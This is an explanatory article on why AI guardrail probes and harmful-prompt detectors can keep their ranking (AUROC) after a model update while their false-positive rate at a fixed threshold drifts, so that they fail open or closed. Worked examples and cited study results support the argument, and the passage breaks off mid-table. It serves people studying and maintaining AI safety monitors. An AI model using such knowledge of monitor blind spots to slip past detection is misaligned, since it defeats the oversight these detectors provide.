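# Why restored ranking does not restore a detector's false-positive rate when score distributions shift

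## What do ranking, a threshold and a false-positive target each measure?

A detector picks out the few items in a stream that somebody should stop or review, such as a prompt that asks a chatbot for help with a crime, or a scan that shows disease. Most detectors give each item a score, which is higher the more suspect the item looks, and flag every item that scores above a threshold. Operators often choose the threshold to meet a false-positive target, such as flagging 1% of benign items, the ones that should pass.

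A threshold chosen this way suits the conditions in which the operator chose it, and those conditions change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes an operator who sets the threshold of a harmful-prompt detector once. The detector computes its scores from a language model's internal states, and a new release that the operator did not schedule then replaces that model. Even if the detector still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones after the change, or engineers repair it until it does, the share of benign prompts above the old threshold may have changed, so that threshold may no longer be suitable. Ranking and threshold depend on different properties of the scores, as an example with ten items shows.

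### Ten scored items

The items in this table are invented. Five are benign and five are positive, meaning that the detector should flag them.

| Item | Score | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | positive |
| B | 8.4 | positive |
| C | 7.6 | benign |
| D | 7.0 | positive |
| E | 6.2 | positive |
| F | 5.5 | benign |
| G | 4.3 | positive |
| H | 4.3 | benign |
| I | 2.8 | benign |
| J | 1.5 | benign |

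With the threshold, T, at 5.5, the detector flags every item that scores above 5.5, which is A to E. These include one of the five benign items, so the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign items flagged, is 20%. They also include four of the five positive items, so the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of positive items flagged, is 80%. The two rates together make up the operating point. Medical papers usually call the TPR sensitivity, and report specificity, which is one minus the FPR.

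Other thresholds give other operating points on the same ten scores:

| Threshold | Items flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | A, B | 0% | 40% |
| 5.5 | A to E | 20% | 80% |
| 5.0 | A to F | 40% | 80% |
| 4.0 | A to H | 60% | 100% |
| 1.0 | all ten | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen benign one, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. It is the average result of comparing every positive item with every benign item, where each comparison counts as 1 if the positive item scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if it scores lower.

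Pairing each of the five benign items with each of the other five gives 25 pairs. A and B each rank above all five benign items. D and E each rank above four and below C. G ranks above I and J and ties with H, which counts as half, so it adds 2.5. The total is 20.5 out of 25, or 0.82. A perfect ranking would score 1, and uninformative scores would average 0.5.

Hanley and McNeil work through a real case in the same way. A reader rated 109 CT images on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these, 58 came from patients without disease and 51 from patients with it. The scores for the 2,958 pairs of one image from each group sum to 2,642, which gives an AUROC of 0.893. If only "definitely abnormal" counts as a flag, the FPR is 2 in 58, about 3%, and the TPR is 33 in 51, about 65%. If "probably abnormal" counts as well, the FPR rises to 22% and the TPR to 86%.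 The AUROC is 0.893 whichever threshold a hospital chooses, because its calculation doesn't use one.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the scores, only on their order, as Hanley and McNeil point out. Changing item A's score from 9.1 to 9,100 leaves the AUROC of the ten items at 0.82. In *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) contrast this with practical use, where somebody must fix a threshold in advance and apply it to whatever scores the model then produces. A threshold is a number on the score scale, so whether 5.5 is a sensible one depends on where the scores lie.

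### How the threshold follows from benign scores

The operator starts from a target rate, written α, which is the FPR that the threshold is supposed to give. The operator then scores a collection of benign items, the calibration set, sorts the scores, and takes as T the value that a share α of them exceeds. In the table the benign scores are 7.6, 5.5, 4.3, 2.8 and 1.5. With a target rate of 20%, one score in five may lie above the threshold, so T is 5.5. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, who study detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a language model's refusals), write the rule as

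T = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C}),

where s(x) is the score of item x, C is the calibration set and Q₁₋α is the quantile that leaves a share α above it. For a target rate of 1% this is the 99th percentile of the benign scores. Five benign items cannot express a target of 1%, since each of them counts for 20%. Shire and Kim use 1,000 benign prompts in one part of their work and 5,000 in another, so their threshold sits near the tenth-highest benign score in the first case and near the fiftieth in the second.

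Studies differ in whether they flag a score exactly equal to T. Tehabsim and colleagues flag only scores above T. Shire and Kim flag scores at or above T, setting T to the lowest benign score that no more than 1% of the benign calibration items reach. Applied to the table at a target rate of 20%, their rule gives a T of 7.6 instead of 5.5. C is the only benign item flagged at either threshold, but D and E lie between the two, so the TPR is 40% at 7.6 and 80% at 5.5. With thousands of benign scores, neighbouring scores are usually much closer together, and the choice of rule matters little unless many items tie.

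Positive items don't affect the threshold or its FPR. Suppose the five positive items in the table had all scored 1.0, below every benign item. The AUROC would drop from 0.82 to 0, and the TPR from 80% to 0%, but T would still be 5.5 and the FPR would still be exactly 20%. A detector can therefore meet its false-positive target even if it detects no positive items. This also means an operator needs no examples of harm to set the threshold or check its FPR, only benign items that resemble the ones the detector will score in use.

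The realised FPR is the share of benign items outside the calibration set that score above T. It will seldom equal the target rate exactly, even when nothing has changed, because the calibration set is only a sample. The gap matters only if it is larger than sampling would produce.

### Why the target is usually low

According to Tehabsim and colleagues, even a modest FPR can be a problem because most traffic to a widely used service is benign. If a service receives one million benign items a day, a detector with an FPR of 1% raises 10,000 false alarms a day, and at 15% it raises 150,000. In the worst case that Shire and Kim measured, the FPR at an unchanged threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after a model update.

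If that day's traffic also includes 1,000 harmful items, the prevalence, or share of positive items, is about 0.1%. A detector that catches 800 of them at an FPR of 1% is right in roughly one flag out of 14. At an FPR of 15%, even a detector that caught all 1,000 would be right in only about one flag out of 151. A human reviewer would give up on that queue, and if the detector blocks what it flags, 150,000 ordinary requests fail.

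An FPR that is too low is easier to miss than one that is too high, because it doesn't generate complaints. In the table, raising the threshold from 5.5 to 8.0 removes the only false alarm but also halves the TPR, from 80% to 40%. Shire and Kim say that a detector "fails closed" when its FPR at least doubles, and "fails open" when its FPR falls to half or less, which leaves the operator with a more permissive filter than the one they chose.

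The AUROC is also a limited measure of detection at a low false-positive target, even before the scores shift. The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives a second interpretation of the AUROC, as the average TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. In principle, a detector could catch nothing at an FPR of 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

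Milder versions occur in practice. MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious examples at successive layers of the language model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its AUROC averaged 0.962 over twelve families of jailbreak. With a threshold set for a 1% FPR on prompts from real users, it caught an average of 17.4% of attacks across the same families. The realised FPR was 0.6%, so the threshold was somewhat stricter than intended, but even at a 5% target MTK caught only 74.2% of attacks on average.

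### Probes, and two meanings of "calibration"

Much of the recent evidence on thresholds comes from probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's activations. The model processes text in layers, and activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or piece of a word). Tehabsim and colleagues find such internal signals attractive because they may retain evidence of malicious intent after an attacker has reworded the prompt.

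Shire and Kim use a simple linear probe. They average one layer's activations over the prompt's tokens, then standardize each resulting number using its mean and standard deviation in the training prompts. The score is s(x) = w·z(x) + b, where z(x) is the vector of standardized numbers, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. They fit w and b by logistic regression on prompts labelled harmful or benign, then choose the threshold separately, using benign prompts held out from training.

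Logistic regression also provides a standard way to turn the score into a number between 0 and 1, which people may read as a probability. In much of machine learning, "calibrated" means that this reading is correct. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of this property, called probability calibration, as P(Y = 1 | s(x)) = s(x). For example, among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a risk of 0.3, 30% have the condition. Probability calibration is valuable when a decision depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point is a probability of 10%, and a doctor can act on that figure only if 10% of the patients assigned a 10% risk have the condition.

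A detector can be called calibrated because its scores work as probabilities or because its threshold keeps its target rate. The second sense is the one that concerns false alarms. Shire and Kim use "calibrated" in this sense, to mean that a guardrail's operating point at the fixed threshold is as intended.

Neither property implies the other. The scores in the ten-item table cannot be probabilities, since most exceed 1, yet the threshold of 5.5 meets its 20% target. For the converse, Flores and colleagues mention a forecast that gives every case the same score. If that score equals the prevalence, the forecast has perfect probability calibration. But because all benign items tie, any threshold flags either all of them or none, so it cannot flag 1%. From here on, "calibration" alone refers to the threshold and its target rate.

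### A changed model and a changed population

The operator set the threshold under one set of conditions, the source, and the detector now runs under another, the target (which is separate from the target rate, α). Tehabsim and colleagues use the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to preserve its intended FPR from one benign population to another. The idea extends naturally to a change of model. In either case, calibration transfers if a threshold set on the source still gives its target rate on the target.

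In the first kind of change, the same items get different scores. Shire and Kim keep the prompts, the probe and the threshold T fixed, and replace the language model whose activations the probe reads. The same benign prompt then produces different activations and so a different score, which may fall on the other side of T.

The second kind of shift changes the items but not how they are scored. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and apply them to ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real users. Benign prompts from real users may score higher as a group than the curated ones used to set the threshold, in which case more than a share α of them lie above T.

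A change in prevalence alone belongs to neither kind. If harmful prompts become ten times as common while the benign ones stay the same, the FPR does not change, because it is calculated only from benign prompts. The proportion of flags that are correct does change, as does the share of traffic flagged. An operator who watches only the share of traffic flagged could mistake a rise in attacks for a fault in the threshold.

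In three of the updates that Shire and Kim examined, the text that reached the model changed along with the model itself. One release added a default block of system instructions before the user's prompt, another reworded its default instructions, and a third update switched from raw text to a chat format. Shire and Kim do not separate the effects of the two changes in those cases.

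## Why can ranking be restored while the threshold misses its target?

A linear probe's score is s(x) = w·z(x) + b, and the constant b doesn't affect which of two prompts scores higher. If a model update has the same effect as adding 1 to b, every prompt scores 1 higher and the order stays the same. Doubling w and b doubles every score, which also preserves the order. Refitting the probe after an update can easily offset or stretch the scores in this way, and so can realignment, which maps the new model's activations back towards the old ones so that the old probe can be used on them. The repaired detector may rank prompts as well as the original did, but the old threshold need not give the target false-positive rate on the new scale.

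### Why the AUROC doesn't change

Adding a constant and doubling are both strictly increasing functions, which means that a higher input always gives a higher output. Suppose the same strictly increasing function g maps every item's old score to its new one, whether the item is benign or positive. Then g preserves the order of any positive item's score s⁺ and any benign item's score s⁻, including ties. The comparison between them has the same value before and after: 1 if s⁺ is higher, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if s⁺ is lower. The AUROC is the average of these comparisons over all such pairs, so it cannot change. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the result this way in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* for language models that judge other models' answers.

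Roberts and colleagues state that the whole ROC curve also stays the same when any strictly monotonic function is applied to the scores, but the function must be increasing, since a decreasing one would reverse the ranking. They conclude that a model can have equally good AUROCs on validation and test data even when the best threshold for one is far from the best threshold for the other.

The old threshold now selects a different point on the ROC curve. An item with old score s is now above T if g(s) > T, which means s > g⁻¹(T). Shifting every score is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold in the opposite direction. In the ten-item table, adding 1.5 to every score with the threshold still at 5.5 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 4.0. The detector then flags A to H, so the FPR rises from 20% to 60% and the TPR from 80% to 100%. Subtracting 2.5 from every score is equivalent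 to raising the threshold to 8.0, which gives an FPR of 0% and a TPR of 40%. The AUROC is 0.82 for the original scores and after either shift.

Even a perfect ranking does not protect the FPR from a small shift in scores. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on verifying the faithfulness of language models' written reasoning, describes a family of score distributions in which every positive item outscores every benign one, but an arbitrarily large share of both lies arbitrarily close to the threshold T. If nearly all the benign items score just below T, a tiny increase in every score raises the FPR from 0% to nearly 100% while the AUROC stays at 1.

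### The false-positive rate on the target

Let F_S(t) be the share of benign items that score t or less on the source, and F_T(t) the same share on the target. (The subscript T stands for "target" here, and T alone is still the threshold.) In this notation, the quantile rule for the threshold is

T = F_S⁻¹(1 − α).

On the target, the share of benign items above that same number is 1 − F_T(T). Substituting for T gives

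realised FPR = 1 − F_T(F_S⁻¹(1 − α)).

The inner function uses the source's benign scores to convert the target rate α into a threshold, and the outer function uses the target's benign scores to convert that threshold back into a rate. If the two benign distributions are the same, the functions cancel and the result is α. With real data, sampling error affects the result twice, because the operator estimates the threshold from one finite set of benign items and the rate from another.

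The formula includes no scores from positive items, so the AUROC, which depends on how positive items compare with benign ones, cannot determine the FPR. Restoring the AUROC after a change does not constrain where the benign scores lie. Shire and Kim found that in released model updates, the FPR at an unchanged threshold moved while the AUROC changed little.

The formula also shows that calibration transfers if the source and target benign distributions agree at T, with a share 1 − α of scores at or below T in each, even if they differ elsewhere. Suppose that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the source, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.57 on the target. Both distributions have their 99th percentile at about 2.33, so a threshold set for a 1% FPR on the source still gives 1% on the target. But a threshold set for 5% would give 12.9% on the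 target, and one set for 0.1% would give about 0.012%. An operator who has confirmed the FPR at one intended rate therefore can't assume that it holds at another.

### A worked example

Suppose again that benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let positive scores be normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A random positive score minus a random benign score is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, which is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.326. The table shows the results at that threshold when every score changes in the same way.

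| Change to every score | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Add 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Subtract 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.983 | 6.0% | 93% |

The upward shift raises the TPR from 75% to 95%, but on a service with a million benign items a day, it also raises daily false alarms from 10,000 to about 92,000. An operator who tested only on harmful items would take the shift for an improvement because they wouldn't measure the false alarms. After the downward shift, there are about 440 false alarms a day, but the detector misses nearly two thirds of the harmful items.

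Multiplying the scores by 1.5 raises the FPR to six times its target but leaves the average benign score at zero, so comparing that average before and after would not reveal the change. In every row, applying the same change to the threshold as to the scores would restore the original rates of 1% and 75%. The threshold would become 3.326 after the upward shift, 1.326 after the downward shift, and 3.489 after the stretch.

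### Why stricter targets can be more fragile

The same upward shift of 1 multiplies the false-positive rate (FPR) by a larger factor when the target rate is lower. With normal benign scores, a threshold set for 5% gives an FPR of 26% after the shift, which is 5.2 times the target. A threshold set for 1% gives 9.2 times its target, and one set for 0.1% gives 18 times. The absolute increase is smaller at lower targets, falling from 21 percentage points in the 5% case to 1.7 points in the 0.1% case. The relative increase probably matters more to an operator who has hired enough reviewers for the intended number of false alarms.

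The pattern depends on the shape of the upper tail of the benign scores. If every score rises by a small amount δ, the benign items that were within δ below the threshold T now cross it. Their share of all benign items is roughly δ·f(T), where f is the density of benign scores. Dividing by α, the share already above the threshold, gives the relative increase in the false-positive rate, δ·f(T)/α. The ratio f(T)/α is called the hazard rate. For a normal distribution, it grows as T increases because the tail thins ever faster, so a stricter threshold has more benign items just below it relative to the number above it.

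How much a shift raises the FPR depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. The next table shows how many times larger the FPR becomes when every score rises by 1, for three invented distributions of benign scores. In the exponential case, the share of scores above t is e⁻ᵗ, and in the power-law case it is 1/t³ (for t of at least 1).

| Target rate | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
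| 5% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

All target rates are equally fragile with an exponential tail, while stricter targets are safer with a power-law tail. The type of change also matters. Multiplying exponential scores by 1.5 raises the FPR by a factor of 4.6 at a 1% target and 10 at a 0.1% target, but multiplying power-law scores by 1.5 raises it by a factor of about 3.4 at any target. It is therefore reasonable to expect stricter targets to be more fragile when benign scores have a thin tail, but this isn't true in general. It is also hard to check on a small sample, because only about one benign item in 1,000 scores above a threshold set for a 0.1% FPR.

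For the same reason, the distance between the old threshold and the correct one is a poor measure of how far the false-positive rate is from its target. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction sets, which are lists of labels built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change an error stated in score units, but not one stated as a probability. A threshold can be far off with little effect on the false-positive rate if very few scores lie near the relevant quantile, while a small displacement has a large effect if many do.

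### When the ranking changes too

So far, the same map has applied to all scores, but a real shift can change benign and positive scores differently. In the worked example, if only the benign scores rise by 1, the FPR is 9.2%, as before, but the AUROC falls to 0.921 because the gap between the two groups has narrowed. If only the benign scores fall by 1, the AUROC rises to 0.998 and the FPR drops to 0.04%. The TPR stays at 75% at the old threshold, although a lower threshold could now catch 95% of positive items at the intended 1% FPR.

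If the positive scores instead fall by 2 and the benign scores don't change, the AUROC drops to 0.760 and the TPR to 9.2%, but the FPR stays at exactly 1%.

Applying the same increasing map to all scores leaves AUROC unchanged, but AUROC can also stay the same without such a map if as many positive-negative pairs swap order in one direction as in the other. In that case, a new threshold can restore the FPR without necessarily restoring the old TPR.

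#### Groups that shift by different amounts

Traffic usually contains several groups, such as languages or topics, and a change may move their scores by different amounts. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, note that a common strictly increasing map cannot alter the AUROC of the pooled traffic, but that a separate map for each group can. In one of their constructions, the benign items in group number G score 4G and the positive items score 4G + 1. With two groups, the benign scores are 4 and 8 and the positive scores 5 and 9. Within each group the ranking is perfect. Across groups, however, a positive item from group 1 scores 5 and loses to a benign item from group 2, which scores 8. If half of each group is positive, the pooled AUROC is

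½ + ½(q₁² + q₂² + … + q_K²),

where K is the number of groups and q₁ to q_K are their shares of the traffic. The sum in brackets is the probability that two random items come from the same group, in which case the positive one always wins. Otherwise the higher-numbered group wins, which is right half the time. Two equal groups give 0.75 and ten give 0.55, even though the AUROC within every group is 1.

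Such a large displacement between groups would be hard to miss, but a moderate one might go unnoticed. If every score in the worked example rises by 1 in half of the traffic and stays the same in the other half, the pooled AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.971. The overall FPR, however, rises to 5.1%, the average of 9.2% in the shifted group and 1% in the other. A single new threshold of about 3.08 would bring the overall rate back to 1%, but it would flag about 1.9% of benign items in the shifted group and 0.1% in the other.

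Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, reports a real case where ranking was better within groups than in the pooled data. He trained probes on five language models to separate openly harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. He then applied the probes, unchanged, to 70 pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. The AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on the original kind of data but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the pooled pairs, although the harmful request outscored its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Topics evidently differ in how high their requests score, so a harmless request on one topic can outscore a harmful one on another.

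At the unchanged thresholds, these probes flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts chosen to be challenging, the same probes at the same thresholds flagged at most 1.2%. The formula above allows for this difference because the two sets of benign prompts have different score distributions. But new thresholds were not enough to fix the errors on the pairs. When Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the FPR was still 23% to 33%. There are few pairs, and language models wrote them, though Schwarz reviewed each one, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary traffic. The results do show that some of the error can come from the ranking, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

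#### Varshney's test of a shift against a loss of signal

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares the two kinds of damage. The paper concerns quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Some quantizers add a constant offset to individual channels of the activations, so quantization could realistically shift all of a probe's scores by the same amount. Varshney simulated 1,200 examples with 64 features each and altered them in known ways. "Translation" moves all scores by a constant. "Attenuation" shrinks the examples only along the direction that the probe reads. Other directions also contribute to the score, so attenuation weakens the signal relative to the noise, unlike the uniform stretch in the worked example.

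The table gives the AUROC, the accuracy at the old threshold and the accuracy after choosing a new threshold.

| Alteration | AUROC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 73.5% | 71.9% |
| Small translation | 0.804 | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| Large translation | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% |
| Attenuation to 0.6 | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Attenuation to 0.3 | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% |
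| Translation and attenuation to 0.6 | 0.759 | 64.8% | 68.5% |

A large translation lowers accuracy to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Choosing a new threshold recovers 91% of the accuracy lost relative to a probe retrained on the altered data. After attenuation, a new threshold recovers only 17% and 37% in the two cases, because the information is no longer in the score. When translation and attenuation occur together, the AUROC is 0.759, the same as for attenuation alone, so it does not reveal the translation.

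Varshney measured accuracy, which mixes both kinds of error, not the FPR. The alterations were also artificial, so the test shows what the AUROC can and can't detect but, as Varshney acknowledges, not how often translation or attenuation occurs. Varshney recommends distinguishing the two by regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same items. After a pure translation, the points lie on a straight line of slope 1. After attenuation to 0.6, the slope was 0.69 and the points scattered around the line.

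### Why probability calibration on the source doesn't help

Converting scores to probabilities does not reliably make a threshold transfer if the conversion is learned from labelled source examples, even though a probability of 0.9 ought to mean the same thing everywhere. Three standard methods all learn the conversion from labelled examples. Platt scaling computes a·s + b from the score s and applies the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Temperature scaling starts from a score that is already a probability and divides its log-odds by one constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

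Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling both convert scores using a fitted, strictly increasing function g. The threshold T becomes g(T) on the new scale, and an item with score s has g(s) > g(T) exactly when s > T. The detector therefore flags the same items as before, on both the source and the target.

In the worked example, if half the source items are positive, the correct conversion from score s to probability is the logistic function of 3s − 4.5, and the threshold of 2.326 becomes a probability of 0.923. A benign item that scored 1.326 on the source had a probability of 0.37. When all scores rise by 1, the same item scores 2.326 and the old conversion gives it 0.923, right at the threshold. After the shift, 9.2% of benign items exceed 0.923, the same share that exceeds the raw threshold of 2.326.

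Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, provides some empirical support, although his measure is again accuracy. He tested eleven methods of judging whether a generated text is faithful to its source, on nine data sets. For each data set, he fitted the conversion from scores to probabilities on the other eight and classified the texts at a probability of 0.5. Average accuracy was 64.0% with Platt scaling, 64.1% with isotonic regression, and 64.1% when he instead searched for the best single threshold on the raw scores. The results for individual methods differ by more than these averages do, but converting scores to probabilities brought no general advantage.

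On SummEval, a collection of summaries, one method had an AUROC of 0.772 but an accuracy of 21.3%, far worse than guessing. Three others had accuracies of 18.4% or 18.5%, which are so close that these methods probably assigned nearly every summary the same label. Differences in prevalence between the data sets may explain some of the low accuracy, since they also affect where a probability of 0.5 should fall.

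*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measures both the probability error and the threshold error of one detector, a probe that tests whether a language model is complying with a request. Its Platt-scaled probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 in other domains. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across 380 ordered pairs of domains. A threshold set for a 5% FPR in one domain gave a median FPR of 7% in the others, but in one case in twenty the FPR was 26% or higher.

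The conversion changes nothing except in two cases. Isotonic regression gives the same probability to all scores on one step, so items with different raw scores become tied, and the detector must flag all of them or none. Platt scaling can also fit a slope so close to zero that different scores get almost the same probability. Afrin and Shihab found slopes below 0.01 in 20% of their fits. These cases change the AUROC and possibly the FPR, but neither has a mechanism that moves the FPR towards its target.

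In the other case, an operator converts the scores and then keeps a round-number threshold such as 0.5. That does change which items pass, because it amounts to choosing a new threshold without examining the target. Afrin and Shihab tried this with language models that estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and accepted answers rated 0.5 or higher. Platt scaling fitted on other subject areas cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the decision loss, on a scale they had fixed beforehand, from 0.507 to 0.728.

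A conversion fitted on the target, by contrast, contains information about where the target's scores lie. In 448 transfers between subject areas, Afrin and Shihab found that Platt scaling fitted on the source made the probabilities worse than the raw ones 34% of the time, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled target examples made them worse 9% of the time. They tested each transfer on only 24 items, so individual results are noisy, but the difference was in the same direction when a second model wrote the answers.

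*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) finds something similar for encoders, models that turn texts into vectors that can be compared for similarity. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, one encoder accepted 17.5% of a set of text pairs as similar and another accepted 84.5%. Between 29% and 73% of the accepted pairs were in fact similar, depending on the encoder. After a separate increasing conversion was fitted to each of six encoders' scores, that range was 79% to 86% at the same threshold. The conversions helped because each was fitted to the scores it would convert, and they did not improve any encoder's ranking of the pairs.

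### A change in prevalence alone

A change in prevalence alone leaves F_T equal to F_S, so the FPR stays at its target rate. Flores and colleagues call this situation label shift, and define it as a change in how common each class is while the distribution of items within each class stays fixed. The TPR is therefore unchanged as well, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, combines both rates with the prevalence π:

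precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

With the FPR of 1% and TPR of 75% from the worked example, the results are as follows.

| Prevalence | FPR | Precision | Share of traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 43% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1% | 89% | 8.4% |

Across these rows the share of traffic flagged varies nearly eightfold.

Probabilities have to change with prevalence, because an item with the same score is less likely to be positive when positive items are rarer. Flores and colleagues give the correction from Bayes' rule: multiply the odds of each prediction by the new prevalence odds and divide by the old ones. This is another strictly increasing map, so it does not change the AUROC. But if the operator applies it and keeps flagging everything above a probability of 0.5, the FPR changes. In the worked example, it is 6.7% when half the items are positive,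 1.3% at a prevalence of 10% and 0.12% at 1%, even though the probabilities are correct each time. The FPR has to vary because a fixed threshold on correct probabilities keeps the relative weight of misses and false alarms fixed.

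## What happens to a fixed threshold when the model behind the scores changes?

Engineers can often repair a probe's ranking after a model update, possibly without new labelled examples. The main evidence is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained linear probes on the activations of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes and altered the models in twelve ways.

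Some of the updates were quantization. Others were fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which learns a small correction to the weights. Engineers can keep the correction separate or merge it into the weights, and in a variant called QLoRA they train it on top of a quantized model. Duan compared each probe's AUROC before and after the update for four detection tasks, six layers and five training subsamples. Duan completed 2,520 combinations, called cells, and the results differed sharply by type of update.

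| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The drop in AUROC also varied by task. It was 0.05 or more in 57% of cells for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that tell dangerous requests from similar but harmless ones.

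Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was therefore still in the activations, but the old probes no longer decoded it correctly. Realignment relies on this information and uses a map that an engineer can fit by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models. Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need a repair, and realignment succeeded in all of the other 111. Control maps, which used random rotations or mismatched pairs of prompts, made the AUROC much worse.

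Duan counted a repair as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or restored the AUROC above 0.70. The second condition looks lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 meets it without any repair. But the recoveries were usually much better than the rule requires. For the personal-information probes, which had lost the most, the best AUROC after realignment was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

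None of these figures is the FPR at the old threshold, which Shire and Kim point out Duan does not report. Duan does report recall (another name for the TPR) at an FPR of 1%, and the median change was a loss of 10 percentage points for the harmfulness probes. But this is a point on the ROC curve, the share of positive items a probe would catch if somebody chose a threshold that flagged 1% of benign items on the updated model. An operator who keeps the old threshold also needs to know what share of benign items it now flags.

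A new threshold also cannot help if the scores no longer rank texts correctly. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* describes a simulation in which small perturbations to a text's embedding, the vector that a safety classifier reads, cut the AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is chance level. The classifier's average confidence dropped by only 14%. That drift was artificial, and the released updates that Shire and Kim studied did not damage the ranking to a comparable degree.

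### Eighteen old thresholds after real updates

Shire and Kim examined 16 updates between publicly available models, in two phases. The seven Phase 1 updates start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Six replace it with the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the seventh replaces it with a newer base model. Of the nine Phase 2 updates, four are new releases of chat models and five are successive steps in the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Shire and Kim tested two of the Phase 1 updates on a second data set, which makes 18 cells (pairs of an update and a data set) in all.

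For each cell, they trained five probes on prompts from Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix, two collections with harmful and benign labels. They chose the layer where the probes ranked held-out prompts best on the old model, and set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. They then scored the same prompts on the new model without changing the probe or the threshold. Because a 1% threshold depends on a few very high benign scores, they pooled the benign prompts and split them 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

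The ratios in the table are the FPR after the update divided by the FPR before it, averaged over the five probes and the 1,000 divisions. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains a model on example answers, and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Update | Prompts | FPR ratio, 1% target | FPR ratio, 5% target | TPR before and after (1% target) | Change in AUROC |
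|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 5.2 | 0.396, 0.791 | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0.713, 0.894 | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 3.0 | 0.413, 0.681 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.420, 0.541 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.696, 0.798 | +0.005 |
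| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.411, 0.535 | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.371, 0.427 | +0.004 |
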